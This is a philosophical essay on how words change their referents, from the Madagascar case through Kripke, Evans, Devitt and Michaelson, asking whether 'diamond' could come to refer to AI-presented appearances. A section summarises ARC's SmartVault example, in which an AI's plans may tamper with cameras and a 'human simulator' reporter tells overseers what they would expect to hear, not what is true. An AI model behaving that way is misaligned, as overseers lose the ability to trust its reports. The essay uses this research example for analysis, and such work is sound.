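# Reference Shift When People Learn About the World Through AI

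## The Madagascar case and the question it raises about AI

Reference is the relation between a word and its referent, the thing or kind of thing that speakers use the word to talk about. A word's referent can change over time. Speakers sometimes change it on purpose, as when someone gives a dog the name of an emperor, but philosophers of language have worried more about unintended changes. Their standard example is "Madagascar", which originally named part of the African mainland and now names the large island off its south-eastern coast. The British philosopher Gareth Evans popularized the example in *The Causal Theory of Names* (1973), as an objection to the account of names that Saul Kripke had given a year earlier.

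The Madagascar case matters for AI because an AI system can stand between people and the things they talk about. People have AI-mediated contact with something when they perceive it or are told about it through an AI system's output, as when they see a room only on a screen the system controls or learn of an event only from a chatbot. If a name could shift from a coast to an island while every speaker tried to keep using it for the coast, ordinary words might also shift from things in the world to the images and statements that AI systems present. Anyone who wants an AI system to tell people the truth would then need to know whether people's words refer to those things or to the system's output.

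### How the name reached the island

Marco Polo travelled to China and back between 1274 and 1295, according to *Madagascar avant Madagascar* (Altomare, 2014). His book has a chapter on a place whose name appears in the manuscripts as Madeigascar, Magastar and several other spellings. Polo describes it as one of the richest islands in the world, a thousand miles south of Socotra and four thousand miles around. He writes that four elders govern its Muslim inhabitants, who eat no meat but camel, and that it has more elephants than any other country.

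Polo's description does not fit Madagascar. The French scholar Paul Pelliot argued in *Notes on Marco Polo* that Polo was repeating what he had heard about Mogadishu, the port on the Somali coast, during his voyage from India to Hormuz. Polo puts the place between Socotra and Zanzibar, which fits only Mogadishu. He calls it an island, but this is a smaller problem than it seems. The Arabic word *jazira* covers both islands and peninsulas, and Polo also calls Zanzibar an island, about 2,000 miles around, where he must mean a stretch of mainland. Pelliot attributed the name itself to copyists. One manuscript has Mogdaxo where others have Madeigascar, and the main French manuscript has Mogelasio in its list of chapters. The spellings in between make it fairly easy to see how scribes got from Mogdaxo to Madeigascar.

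Henry Yule, as Pelliot records, accepted that most of Marco Polo's description could only be of Mogadishu but still credited him with the first clear mention of the island of Madagascar. The editor Benedetto was sure that Polo meant the island and thought he had probably confused it with the port. Benedetto relied on the distance Polo gave from Socotra, which is weak evidence because Polo's distances are often fanciful. Altomare reports that editors now agree on Mogadishu.

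Mapmakers then drew an island to go with the garbled name. Martin Behaim put Madagascar on the globe he made in Nuremberg in 1492, with captions from Polo, and Francesco Rosselli drew it on his world map of about 1493. Neither outline was based on the real island, which Arab sailors knew under other names and European sailors had not yet reached. The first Portuguese ship to sight it was from Pedro Álvares Cabral's fleet, probably on 10 August 1500, according to *La découverte de Madagascar par les Portugais au XVIe siècle*. Altomare gives the captain as Diogo Dias. The day is the feast of Saint Lawrence, and the Portuguese called the island São Lourenço, although "Madagascar" was already on maps.

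In the middle of the 16th century, the Venetian geographer Giovanni Battista Ramusio headed Polo's chapter with words that mean "of the great island of Magastar, now called San Lorenzo". Altomare credits him with being the first to equate Polo's island with the one the Portuguese had found. In a note on his world map of 1569, Mercator made the same identification and extended it to Menouthias, an island from Ptolemy's ancient geography.

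John Burgess (2014), in *Madagascar revisited*, traces the history behind Evans's example and dates the decisive shift to the 16th century, not the 17th. The work of Ramusio and Mercator supports the earlier date. There is some evidence for the later one, since travellers in the first half of the 17th century met a people in the south-east of the island whose name they wrote as Matacasi or Madegache, and they may well have connected it with the name Polo used. But the same travellers said that "Madagascar" was a geographers' name, unknown there, and Pelliot noted that Ramusio had applied it to the island by the mid-16th century.

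Philosophers tell a shorter story. Evans took his from Isaac Taylor's *Names and Their History* (1898), where Polo misunderstands a hearsay report from Malay or Arab sailors and the name changes its reference as a result. Kripke's one-sentence version has Polo himself applying a native name to an island. Michaelson (2022), in *The Vagaries of Reference*, acknowledges that he is fictionalising. In his version, Dias's crew find an island where their maps show one and call it Madagascar on the spot, though he notes that they really called it Saint Lawrence. He also has cartographers drawing a labelled island for several hundred years before Dias, whereas the labelled examples Altomare discusses date from the 1490s. Each version leaves out some of the history (the scribes' slips, the ambiguity of *jazira*, the imaginary outlines and Ramusio's equation) and attributes the change mainly to one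 or two people's mistakes.

These simplifications do not weaken Evans's objection. It requires a name that began on the mainland, ended on the island, and moved without anyone intending to move it, and the real history meets those conditions about as well as the simplified version. Even Ramusio, who came closest to attaching the name deliberately, seems to have thought he was recording that one island had two names.

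### Kripke's chain and where it fails

Before Kripke, many philosophers held some version of descriptivism, the view that a name refers to whatever fits the descriptions speakers associate with it. Descriptivism has trouble explaining how speakers can refer to someone they know little about or have false beliefs about. Noonan observes in *The Problem of Reference Change* that legends accumulate around a figure like King Arthur and people forget the duller truths about him, yet present-day speakers may still be talking about the man who first bore the name.

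Kripke's alternative, in *Naming and Necessity* (1972), starts with what he called a baptism, in which someone names a thing by pointing at it or describing it. Other people learn the name from that person, and still others learn it from them. This forms a causal chain that links present uses of the name to its introduction. For the referent to stay the same along the chain, each speaker who learns the name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they learned it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark lacks that intention, so the aardvark's name does not refer to the emperor.

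Changes of spelling, on the other hand, do no harm. Michaelson imagines his parents' dog Randy becoming famous online as "Candy" because of a typing error; people who write "Candy" are still writing about the dog. By the same reasoning, the scribes who turned Mogdaxo into Madeigascar did not thereby change what the word referred to. Something else must have done that, and the trouble for Kripke appears when one follows the chain link by link, in the simplified version that philosophers use:

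1. Speakers in East Africa used an early form of "Madagascar" for part of the mainland.
2. Polo learned the name from sailors and intended to refer to whatever they referred to.
3. Polo's readers, mapmakers among them, learned the name from his book with the same intention, and so did the people who learned it from them.
4. If that intention preserves the referent at every link, it preserves the referent along the whole chain, and "Madagascar" still refers to part of the mainland.
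5. But "Madagascar" now refers to the island.
6. So a chain of uses that runs back to a baptism, with the right intention at every link, does not guarantee that a name still refers to the thing its first users gave it to.

Sattig (1998) states the damaging step in *Proper name change*: the chain connected Polo to the mainland, and present speakers are connected to Polo.

Kripke could reply that he had offered a picture of how names work and had never claimed to give sufficient conditions. He discussed the Madagascar case in an addendum, where he suggested that the social character of naming was the key to it. That is a fair defence, but it leaves open when his picture applies and when it fails. Michael Dummett, whose objection Noonan recounts, explained why the picture can't be repaired by requiring that each speaker's intention to preserve the referent *succeed*. If every speaker successfully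 refers to what the previous one referred to, then the last speaker must refer to the same thing as the first, and the causal history is no longer part of the explanation.

Other examples raise the same problem without relying on murky medieval history. Evans also imagined two babies who are switched by mistake soon after their mothers have named them. Everyone now calls one of the grown men Jack, although the mother who chose that name gave it to the other baby. Dummett's own example was Tarock, which is still a game with the Tarot pack in Austria but is now a different card game in Germany, perhaps through a change that no one noticed. Because Tarock is a kind of game rather than a single place or person, the example suggests that words for kinds, such as "diamond", can shift as names can. Noonan counts common nouns among the words that refer, but Michaelson leaves open whether his own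 account of names extends to kinds.

### New beliefs, a new picture and a new referent

People's understanding of a word often changes without changing what the word refers to. In Britain, "robin" refers to a small brown bird with an orange-red breast. Someone who assumed that only male robins sing, and then learns that females sing too, has a new belief about robins, but the word still refers to the same birds.

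Suppose a child in a city sees robins mostly on Christmas cards. The child hears the word "robin" and pictures a round bird in the snow, quite unlike the thin, wet one in the garden in March. The cards have changed the child's typical picture of a robin without changing which birds the word refers to. In North America, the reference itself shifted. English settlers gave the name "robin" to a larger, red-breasted thrush, and their descendants, who learned the word with that bird in front of them, use it to refer to the thrush.

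One can tell these cases apart by asking what would have to be on the lawn for "There's a robin on the lawn" to be true. Learning about the female's song leaves the answer alone, and so does a drawer full of Christmas cards. In Ohio the answer is now a thrush. (The settlers may have known perfectly well that they were stretching the word, so this case does not show that a shift can happen unnoticed. "Madagascar" is the better evidence for that.)

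The same question applies to AI images and the word "diamond". Someone who had seen diamonds only in generated pictures might believe that they glow in the dark, or might always imagine them the size of an egg. The first would be a false belief and the second a misleading mental picture, but in both cases "diamonds" would still refer to the stones. The reference would have shifted only if the truth of "There is a diamond in the box" depended on something other than whether the box contained a stone of that kind.

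### The SmartVault

An imaginary security system can illustrate what that something might be. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, describes the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond. The vault has a camera and many actuators, the movable parts that can stop a thief. An AI system operates the actuators because the action sequences that would defeat a sophisticated robbery are too complicated for a person to follow.

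The central part of the system is the predictor, a trained model that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the system carries out those actions. People look at some of these forecasts and judge whether the outcome looks good. Another model learns to predict their judgements, and the system searches for actions whose forecast footage will be judged good. But footage of a diamond on its pedestal gets a good judgement even if a fake has replaced the diamond or the chosen actions have interfered with the camera. More cameras would help, but a capable enough system might find plans that defeat all of them, and Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case.

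Their idea is to get the answer from the predictor. To forecast correctly what a camera will show after tampering, the predictor must in some form represent the tampering. So they add a reporter, a part of the system that draws on the predictor's inferences about the situation to answer questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. Developers train the reporter on simple cases, where people can be confident of the right answer, and hope that it will still answer truthfully in cases that people cannot judge.

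Two very different reporters could do equally well in training. A direct translator maps the predictor's picture of the world onto human concepts. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, for example, the direct translator finds the points where the diamond is and works out whether they lie inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. A human simulator instead works out what a human would conclude from the footage and the actions. As long as people judge correctly, both reporters give the same answers, so training cannot distinguish between them. If people make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, which copies the mistakes. Their answers differ when something happens that people cannot detect. If a fake sits on the pedestal and the footage looks normal, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers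 that it is still there.

According to the Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report*, the core difficulty is learning to map between an AI system's model of the world and a human's. Most of this difficulty is on the AI side, since nobody knows in advance how a predictor will represent things. The human side looks easier. Christiano and colleagues say that facts such as camera tampering are not "philosophically fraught or particularly difficult to talk about", and this seems right for the vault they describe. The people who ask about the diamond learned the word in a world where jewellers sell diamonds and people wear them, and the vault's screen is only one of their many sources of information.

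### Could the screen make the sentence true?

Suppose the vault stays the same, but over many years AI output comes to cause most of what people say about diamonds. They learn the word from generated pictures and spoken explanations, see diamonds on screens, settle disagreements about diamonds by asking an AI system, and teach the word to children who do the same. Hardly anyone handles a stone. The pedestal in the vault is empty, but the screen shows a diamond on it, and someone looking at the screen says, "The diamond is there." Could that sentence have become true because of what the screen shows?

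In present-day English the sentence is false, and the speaker is mistaken about where a stone is. The Madagascar case gives some reason to think this could change. Anyone who called Madagascar an island while the name still referred to the mainland was also mistaken, but the same words are true today, though nobody decided to change what the name refers to. If the reference of "diamond" shifted in the same way, the speaker would at some point stop being wrong about a stone and start being right about an AI-presented appearance, meaning how something looks or is described in an AI output, whether or not anything in the world matches it. The human simulator's "yes" might then be correct in the new sense of the words, even though the stone would still be somewhere else.

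The comparison has a weakness, though. Before 1500, European readers knew "Madagascar" only from Polo's text and from outlines that nobody had traced from a real coast. This is the part of the story most like learning about the world from AI images, yet the name did not come to refer to the outlines. Michaelson considers two starting points for the modern use of the name, Polo's and Dias's, and on either one it refers to the island, not a drawing. Readers took the drawing to show a real place, and when the Portuguese found a plausible match, geographers gave it the name. People who look at a picture of a diamond likewise normally take it to show a stone.

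Regular contact with a thing might also keep its name from shifting to something else. Jewellers and toolmakers handle diamonds every day and call them diamonds, whereas Polo's readers in Venice or Nuremberg seem to have had no regular dealings with Mogadishu under the garbled name that could have corrected them. Whether this difference would prevent a shift or only slow it depends on what makes a word change its referent, and philosophers have not agreed on that even for Madagascar.

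## Deciding when a word has changed what it refers to

In response to the Madagascar case, philosophers have proposed rival rules for when a word changes its referent. Evans looks for the thing that caused most of what speakers believe about the bearer of a name. Kripke appeals to speakers' new habit of intending to refer to something else, Michael Devitt counts the occasions on which people use a name for something in front of them, and Michaelson looks at what happens after a doubtful use. All four agree that "Madagascar" now names the island, but their rules can yield different results while a change is still under way. If most people came to know diamonds only through AI output, the reference of "diamond" might remain in transition for a long time.

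### The source of what people believe

Evans thought that Kripke had put the causal link in the wrong place. According to *Evans*, the University of Washington's teaching notes on the 1973 paper, Kripke's link runs from the first naming of a thing to a speaker's present use of the name, while Evans's runs from the thing itself, including its features and activities, to the body of information that the speaker associates with the name.

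One of Evans's reasons was an example about forgetting. Someone in a pub hears strangers talking about a certain Louis and asks what Louis did next. The strangers mean Louis XIII of France and, Evans agreed, so does the newcomer. Long afterwards, the newcomer has forgotten the conversation and, through some muddle, thinks that Louis was a basketball player. Kripke's chain still leads back to the king, but Evans saw no interesting sense in which the newcomer is still talking about him. He argued that a word keeps its meaning only while whatever gives it that meaning continues to operate. Sainsbury (2025), in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*, argues that the newcomer does still refer to the king, because the newcomer meant to refer to whoever the strangers were referring to and nothing has prevented that intention from succeeding. On Sainsbury's view, it doesn't matter that the newcomer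 no longer knows this.

Evans did not want to return to descriptivism either, because a description can fit something the speaker has no connection to. Suppose Tom believes the oldest living European is Norwegian, but the oldest living European is an Italian called Giuseppe. Tom does not believe that Giuseppe is Norwegian, because he has no beliefs about Giuseppe at all. Evans compared reference to sight. An object has to cause a person's visual impression for her to see it; matching the impression isn't enough. Similarly, a name can refer to a thing only if that thing caused some of the information that speakers associate with the name.

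Usually several things have caused that information, so Evans took the referent to be its dominant source, meaning its main causal origin. In his example, a youth nicknamed Turnip leaves his village to seek his fortune. Fifty years later a stranger settles nearby as a hermit. The few old villagers who remember the boy mistake the hermit for Turnip, and younger people pick up the name from them. The old villagers would admit their mistake if they learned the truth. After they die, who the name refers to depends on what they passed on. If they said little about the boy, nearly everything the others believe about "Turnip" comes from the hermit, and the name has become his. But if they told many stories about the boy, and the stories still matter to the village, he may remain the dominant source even though nobody alive has met him and the villagers see the hermit every day.

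Evans also told two stories about Napoleon. In one, an impostor takes over Napoleon's name and role while Napoleon is still an unknown officer, and then rises to power. Almost everything people now believe about Napoleon comes from the impostor, so they should say that Napoleon began by impersonating an unknown officer. In the other story, the impostor takes over very late. Then people should say that someone impersonated Napoleon towards the end of his career, and that Napoleon did not fight at Waterloo.

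Both verdicts depend on how people would react to the discovery. In a passage that Noonan quotes, Evans writes that dominance "is meant to capture those differences" in reaction. We can therefore use a reaction test for reference, asking what speakers would say their word had referred to if they learned all the facts. If the villagers would say that the hermit isn't Turnip after all, they are still using the name for the boy.

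The reaction test is convenient because nobody has to count or date anything. But speakers may react differently from one another or not know what to say. Someone who has just learned the facts may also decide on the spot how to use the word from then on, in which case her reaction is poor evidence of what she meant the day before. The University of Washington notes add that Evans leaves several of his main terms vague, including dominance, and that he too ends up with something closer to a picture than a theory.

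### Noonan's criticism of Evans

Noonan doubts that Evans found a third position between Kripke and the descriptivists. Descriptivists can allow that some descriptions speakers associate with a name mention causes, such as "the person who wrote these books" or "the thing from which these uses of the name derive". Philosophers call this version causal descriptivism. If Evans's theory differs from it, there should be a possible case in which the two assign different referents to a name because the dominant source of speakers' information is not the thing that best satisfies the descriptions that matter most to them.

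Noonan argues that no such case is possible. Evans identifies the dominant source by asking what informed speakers would say, but a descriptivist can identify the most important descriptions the same way, as the ones informed speakers would go by. If the hermit is the dominant source, villagers who learned the facts would say that the hermit is Turnip and the boy is not, so the boy doesn't satisfy the most important descriptions. If the boy does satisfy them, the villagers would say that the hermit is not Turnip, so the hermit isn't the dominant source. The villagers can't react both ways, so the two theories never disagree.

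Evans had offered one case that might have distinguished them. He imagined a person who fits everything we believe about Aristotle but has no causal connection to us, and he thought it absurd that our name could refer to that person. Noonan replies that this person would not fit those beliefs. Our most important beliefs about Aristotle include that he wrote certain works and that our use of the name comes from him, and neither could be true of someone with no causal connection to us.

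The argument seems right about dominance as Evans defined it. If being the dominant source just means being the thing that informed speakers would pick, then dominance can't explain why they pick it. The argument removes Evans's explanation of the Turnip and Napoleon cases, though he may still be right about them.

A follower of Evans could avoid this problem by measuring dominance in some other way, for instance by the share of speakers' information that each thing caused. The two theories would then disagree about a word like "diamond". People who had learned about diamonds from AI output might still believe that diamonds are extremely hard, consist of carbon and come out of the ground. Those beliefs fit stones but not generated pictures. Yet most of the information would have come from the output, if the output counts as a source and not just as a channel, as Polo's book was. A rule based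 on fit would therefore favour the stones, while a rule based on source would favour the output. To apply the new measure, one would have to decide how much each piece of information counts. This is Michaelson's objection to Evans's theory, that applying it requires a complicated voting scheme whose details nobody has filled in.

### Kripke's appeal to habit

*Dubbings-in-trouble* (Galanakis, 2008) quotes the passage in Kripke's addendum about the social character of naming. Kripke wrote that use of the name for the island had become so widespread that it overrode any historical connection with the native name. People use names to communicate with others who speak their language, which ordinarily gives them a reason to use a name as they received it. In this case, the need to communicate gave them a reason to follow the present intention to refer to the island.

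He explained further, using a case of mistaken identity, in a discussion with Dummett and others that the journal *Synthese* published in 1974. Someone sees Jones raking leaves, mistakes him for Smith and says, "Smith is raking leaves." The speaker has a general intention to use "Smith" for Smith and a specific intention, on this occasion, to talk about the man with the rake, and believes they are the same person. The name still refers to Smith, and the speaker will take the remark back on learning that the man is Jones.

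However, specific intentions of this sort can become habits. If a whole community regularly uses a name to talk about the thing in front of them, the intention to refer to *that* thing may become general and override the one they inherited. Kripke said that once this has happened, it is illegitimate to trace the chain back to before the change. He explained that it doesn't happen more often because people have a strong bias towards keeping the referent fixed, even when their beliefs about it are wrong. They have this bias because a speaker whose private belief leads them to use a name for a different thing from everyone else will not be understood.

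Dummett objected that a chain account requiring successful intentions is "indisputably true; but hardly illuminating". Noonan quotes Kripke's reply that success is not really the issue. A speaker can have two intentions without knowing that they conflict, and may pass on only one of them to the next speaker.

Kripke's answer identifies something that can go wrong at a particular link. But he didn't say how common or how settled the new intention must be before it overrides the old one, and he acknowledged that his remarks were vague and tentative. So a slightly different version of Dummett's charge can still be made. The rule that a name refers to the thing first given that name, unless another intention has overridden this, is not much help unless one can recognise the overriding without already knowing what the name refers to. Dummett thought this was possible for the card game Tarock,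 because one can establish which game Germans now use the name for without knowing anything about the name's origin.

Galanakis raises a similar difficulty for the philosophers Michael Pelczar and Joe Rainsbury, who had tried to improve on Kripke. They held that the dubbing of the mainland gradually "went out of force" and a dubbing of the island came into force. Galanakis objects that this may have the explanation backwards, since the new dubbing may have become prominent because people had already begun to use the name for the island. He concludes that explaining reference change requires first explaining how a name's reference passes from one speaker to the next, and when it fails to.

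Noonan challenges Kripke by comparing two of Kripke's examples. In the more famous one, Kripke imagines that the logician Kurt Gödel stole his proof of the incompleteness of arithmetic from a man called Schmidt. Kripke held that a speaker whose only belief about Gödel is that he proved this result still refers to Gödel when using his name. Noonan asks why this should be so when "Madagascar" came to refer to the island. In both cases speakers meant to follow earlier usage, but the description they relied on fits something else.

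Burgess proposed that acquaintance explains why "Madagascar" changed its referent and "Gödel" did not. Users of "Madagascar" are acquainted with the island, directly or through other people, whereas the speaker in the Gödel story has no acquaintance with Schmidt. Noonan rejects this explanation. Kripke himself allows that a person can introduce a name with only a description, so a new use of an old name could begin that way too. According to Noonan, "Gödel" still refers to Gödel because its users think of themselves as members of a community and intend to conform to one another's usage.

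If Burgess is right, "diamond" could shift only to something people are acquainted with, and it is far from clear what a person looking at an AI-generated picture is acquainted with. If Noonan is right, a shared description might give the word a new referent without acquaintance, but deference to other speakers would also work against the shift, however odd their pictures of diamonds had become.

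### Devitt's count of groundings

Devitt keeps Kripke's idea that speakers borrow names from one another, but denies that the first naming alone determines what a name refers to. He set out his theory in *Designation* (1981), and *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names* (Devitt 2025) restates it briefly. A name is grounded in an object when someone uses it as a result of perceiving that object. A baptism usually grounds a name, and so do the many later occasions when friends and colleagues use it in the bearer's presence. An ordinary name therefore has a network of causal chains behind it, and its reference changes when the pattern of groundings changes.

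Devitt also drops Kripke's requirement that borrowers intend to preserve the reference. He describes borrowing as a largely unconscious part of how people acquire words in general. A speaker needn't remember who taught her a name or have any thoughts about its reference. This makes unintended changes in reference less puzzling, because they can happen without anyone failing to do what they intended.

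For a name's reference to change, two causes of people's utterances have to involve different objects. One is the speaker's standing disposition to use the name for a certain object, which fixes what the name designates. The other is the thought she is expressing at the moment, which may come from a different object. In one of Devitt's examples, a cynical journalist in the Vietnam War watches General Westmoreland at his desk and remarks that Napoleon is inventing his body count. He is talking about Westmoreland, but the name he uses still designates Napoleon. In the leaf-raking case, the speaker doesn't notice the difference. If unnoticed differences of this kind become common enough, the name's reference eventually changes. Michaelson notes that Devitt's full account includes a period of indeterminacy before the change is complete.

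In Michaelson's simplified history, the sailors who reached Madagascar would have begun to push the name's reference toward the island as soon as they saw it and used the name for it. Polo had no part in this, since he never perceived the island. Months after landing, the sailors were using the name every day to talk about the island and plan what to do there. Devitt would have to hold that they were still saying false things about a stretch of the African mainland, which Michaelson finds hard to accept. Devitt could reply that one ship's crew does not decide what a name refers to when everyone else uses it. That seems fair, but it is less clear that the reply works for the sailors' conversations with each other.

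Michaelson also objects that Devitt doesn't say how steeply to discount older uses or how much extra weight to give to uses that come from perception, though both affect when the reference changes. A steep discount and a large bonus make names unstable, while small ones leave the sailors misusing the word for a very long time. Michaelson adds that part of the causal theory's appeal was that it seemed to make such voting schemes unnecessary. This isn't enough to refute Devitt, since many real changes have no exact date, and one would expect a period of indeterminacy when a large population changes its habits. But it does make his theory least useful to someone who wants to know whether a change has happened yet.

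### Michaelson's appeal to later use

Michaelson avoids the count by rejecting an assumption he calls Retrospection, which says that everything that determines an utterance's reference has happened by the time of the utterance. Events often have features that depend on what happens later. In one of Michaelson's examples, Louis Armstrong's improvised singing on "Heebie Jeebies" was the first instance of scat only because others later took up the style.

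Michaelson treats mistaken uses of a name in the same way. If people come to use the name routinely to coordinate their thoughts and actions on some new thing, the mistaken use that was the first significant step towards this practice counts as an unintended baptism. Otherwise, it was only a mistake. Michaelson calls this view Futurism. It lets him keep Kripke's chains, because the modern "Madagascar" has its own chain, which starts from an unintended baptism of the island.

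On one version of Futurism, the first sailor's utterance referred to the island immediately. Michaelson prefers to say that it belonged to two practices, referring to the mainland relative to the old one and to the island relative to the new one. He is influenced by the common judgement that someone moved in her sleep to a duplicate of Madagascar would not start referring to the duplicate straight away. Until the old practice dies out, or the speaker's attachment to it weakens enough, it will be hard to say without qualification what such an utterance refers to. So his view also has an awkward middle period, but during it an utterance has two referents, one relative to each practice.

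Michaelson expects many people to find it highly counterintuitive that the reference of an utterance can depend on what others do later. A more practical difficulty is that futurism explains how a new practice begins but, as Michaelson acknowledges, not how one practice displaces another. He is right that anyone who accepts that linguistic practices can die has to face this question. For "diamond", however, it is the main question, because people still call the stones diamonds.

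Sainsbury would object to how all of these philosophers describe the problem, because he argues that a name never changes its referent. "David" is a generic name, a kind of template, and Hume and the philosopher David Kaplan have different specific names made from it. Specific names differ whenever their referents differ. On his view, when Polo tried and failed to join the sailors' practice, he created a second specific name with the same spelling. Likewise, the adults who call the wrong switched baby Jack have unwittingly created a new name. Sainsbury earlier held, in *The Same Name* (2014), that each name traces back to a single originating event and can change its reference.

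For AI, it makes little difference whether we say that a word has changed what it refers to or that a new word has appeared. On Sainsbury's later view, people who had learned "diamond" from AI output might come to use a new word that sounded just like the old one. Someone who heard "The diamond is there" would still need to know whether it was about a stone, and calling the word new wouldn't help her find out. Evans's, Kripke's, Devitt's and Michaelson's rules can all be read as rules for when a new word has appeared, and the same objections apply.

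### From names to "diamond"

Most of this debate concerns names of people and places. Devitt also applies "refer" to common nouns, but stresses that different kinds of word refer in different ways. Michaelson notes that someone could accept Futurism about names and still reject the corresponding view about words for natural kinds. Applying any of these rules to "diamond" therefore takes an extra step.

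A name usually has one bearer in a given use, but "diamond" applies to an enormous number of stones, most of which no one has ever seen. If seeing one stone grounds the word in all the others, the stones must share something that makes the word apply to them all. But each stone is also a crystal, a gem and an expensive object, and just looking at it doesn't determine which of these kinds the word is for. Philosophers call this the qua-problem, and it arises for names too. Pictures make the problem worse, because a person who looks at a screen and says "diamond" might be connecting the word to the picture, to the shape in it or to the kind of stone she takes it to show.

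People also already mistake glass and other imitations for diamonds very often, and call them "diamonds". On a crude count, each of these uses would ground the word in an imitation. But jewellers can test a stone, and speakers call it a fake when they find out what it is. Nothing quite like this is possible for "Madagascar", since no examination of the island could show that it was a fake. As long as people treat a stone's hidden nature as decisive and someone can check it, people can probably misapply "diamond" far more often than a place name without changing what the word refers to.

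A common noun can also gain a meaning without losing the old one, as "diamond" did when it became a word for a shape and a suit of cards. Devitt describes how this happens with metaphors when a figurative use catches on and people repeat it until it becomes a conventional meaning. Heavy exposure to AI images might give "diamond" a second sense, or a broader one that covered both the stones and their appearances. In either case the word would still refer to the stones, whereas "Madagascar" stopped referring to the coast when it came to refer to the island. "The diamond is there" could then be true of an image in one sense and false of the vault in another.

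Finally, speakers differ in how much they deal with diamonds. Sainsbury explains that Evans, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), distinguished the producers of a name, who deal with its bearer and can add information about it, from the consumers, who rely on the producers. Evans drew this distinction for names, but miners, jewellers and toolmakers seem to be producers of "diamond" in much the same sense. If everyone else continues to defer to them, the many people who only ever see pictures of diamonds may have little influence on what the word refers to.

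### An invented case with numbers

A made-up example shows how much depends on the weights Devitt leaves open. Suppose that English speakers' past encounters with actual diamonds have a total weight of 10,000, and that every encounter loses 20% of its weight each year. Each year from now on, speakers have 100 new direct encounters, each with a weight of 1, and 900 encounters with generated images, each with a weight of *w*. The example also assumes that an encounter with an image can ground the word in an AI-presented appearance, which is open to doubt.

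After *n* years, the direct encounters have a total weight of 500 + 9,500 × 0.8ⁿ, and the images have a total weight of 4,500*w* × (1 − 0.8ⁿ). If an image counts for as much as a stone, so that *w* = 1, the stones are still ahead after five years, by about 3,613 to 3,025. After six years the images lead by about 3,320 to 2,990. Smaller values of *w* delay the crossing and eventually prevent it:

| Weight of each image (*w*) | Year in which images first outweigh stones |
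|---|---|
| 1 | 6th |
| 1/2 | 9th |
| 1/4 | 13th |
| 1/8 | 23rd |
| 1/9 or less | never |

The limit is 1/9 because the old encounters eventually fade away and only the yearly additions matter. Each year adds 100 for the stones and 900*w* for the images, and these are equal when *w* is 1/9. The size of the original stock and the rate of fading affect how long a shift takes, but not the limit. With *w* = 1, the images would outweigh the stones in the tenth year if fading were 5% a year, and in the thirteenth if there were no fading. So on this model a long history of handling diamonds can only postpone a shift, but enough continued direct contact can prevent one. If only 10 of each year's 1,000 encounters were with stones, the images would eventually outweigh them for any *w* above 1/99.

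Even when images outweigh the stones, the word's reference may not have changed, because Devitt allows for a period of indeterminacy. Suppose, again arbitrarily, that the reference is indeterminate while images have between one third and two thirds of the total weight. With *w* = 1, this period would begin in the fourth year and end in the ninth.

No theory gives a value for *w*. One can argue for a high value because children in this imagined society learn the word from images and adults use images to settle disputes. Reasons for a low value are that viewers take the images to show stones, that direct perception should count for more, and that most viewers defer to jewellers. All of these considerations are relevant, but none yields a number, so someone who already had an opinion about the case could choose a *w* to match it.

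The reaction test may give a different result from the count in the sixth year. Suppose a speaker learns that the pictures she has seen showed no particular stone, and that "diamond" began as a word for a crystal that jewellers still handle. If she says, "Then I've never seen a real diamond," the stones are still the dominant source in Evans's sense, though she has seen only images, just as the boy could remain the dominant source for villagers who knew only the hermit. If she says that diamonds are the things on screens and that the crystals are only what people modelled them on, the word has shifted. People today would almost certainly give the first answer. It is harder to guess what people would say in a society that had lost all interest in the stones.

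On Kripke's rule, what a word refers to depends on what speakers habitually use it to talk about. The person watching the SmartVault's screen is like the person who mistook Jones for Smith. She has a general intention to use "diamond" for a kind of stone and a specific intention to talk about what she sees, and she believes that both pick out the same thing. Her sentence is therefore about a stone, and it is false. The word would come to refer to appearances only if people normally used it to talk about them, perhaps because they bought, collected and admired the images and no longer cared whether any stone existed. But people who pay for a vault to keep a stone safe do care, so the vault is some evidence that they still intend to use the word for a kind of stone.

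If we extend Futurism from names to kinds, what "diamond" refers to in the sixth year may depend on how people use the word later. Suppose that by the fortieth year the jewellers have gone and people use "diamond" only to coordinate their thoughts and actions on appearances. Then some earlier use of the word will turn out to have started the new practice, and the speaker in the sixth year may have been taking part in both the old practice and the new one. If people instead tire of generated images and go back to wearing stones, what she said was an ordinary mistake about a stone. Someone training a reporter in the sixth year would not know which future was coming, but could find out then how speakers would react to the facts and what they were using the word to do.

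## Tracing what an AI-made image or sentence is about

Evans and Devitt both look for the thing that caused what people believe or say. But when someone sees a diamond on the SmartVault's screen, what she sees has several causes, including the stone, the light it reflects, the camera's lens, the software and the screen. She talks about the stone, the most distant of these causes. To judge whether her words could come to refer to AI output instead, we need to know why words normally refer to the distant cause rather than the nearer ones, and how to tell whether a stone was among the causes of a given output.

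### Why "star" does not refer to telescope images

Almost everything astronomers know about distant stars comes from images and other instrument readings. If a word referred to the nearest cause of its use, "star" would refer to those images, or perhaps to patterns on astronomers' retinas.

Philosophers of mind face the same difficulty about perception. The distance problem, which they usually call the problem of distal content, is to explain why a perception is about a distant thing and not a nearer cause of the same perception. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, illustrates it with a crude theory on which a mental representation is about whatever reliably causes it. Cows reliably cause people to think of cows, but so do cow-shaped impressions on the retina, and the theory gives no reason to say the thought is about the cow rather than the impression. Nobody accepts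 this theory, but better ones have the same problem. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that recent information-based theories still imply that representations are about things at the wrong distance.

People's behaviour can help show what a perception or image is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of seeing a chair across a room. Someone who thought she was seeing only a stream of light would not try to walk over and sit on it. Astronomers also act as if telescope images are about the stars. Bright stars have four spikes in Hubble images and six large ones in James Webb images, but astronomers attribute the spikes to the telescopes and do not suppose that the stars have changed shape.

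Fred Dretske tried to explain how an inner state comes to be about something distant. He began with sea bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which leads them down into sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. A bar magnet can lead them upwards to their deaths. The bacteria have then made a mistake if the state of their magnets represents low oxygen, but not if it represents magnetic north. Dretske concluded that nothing settles which of these the state represents when a creature has only one way of detecting something.

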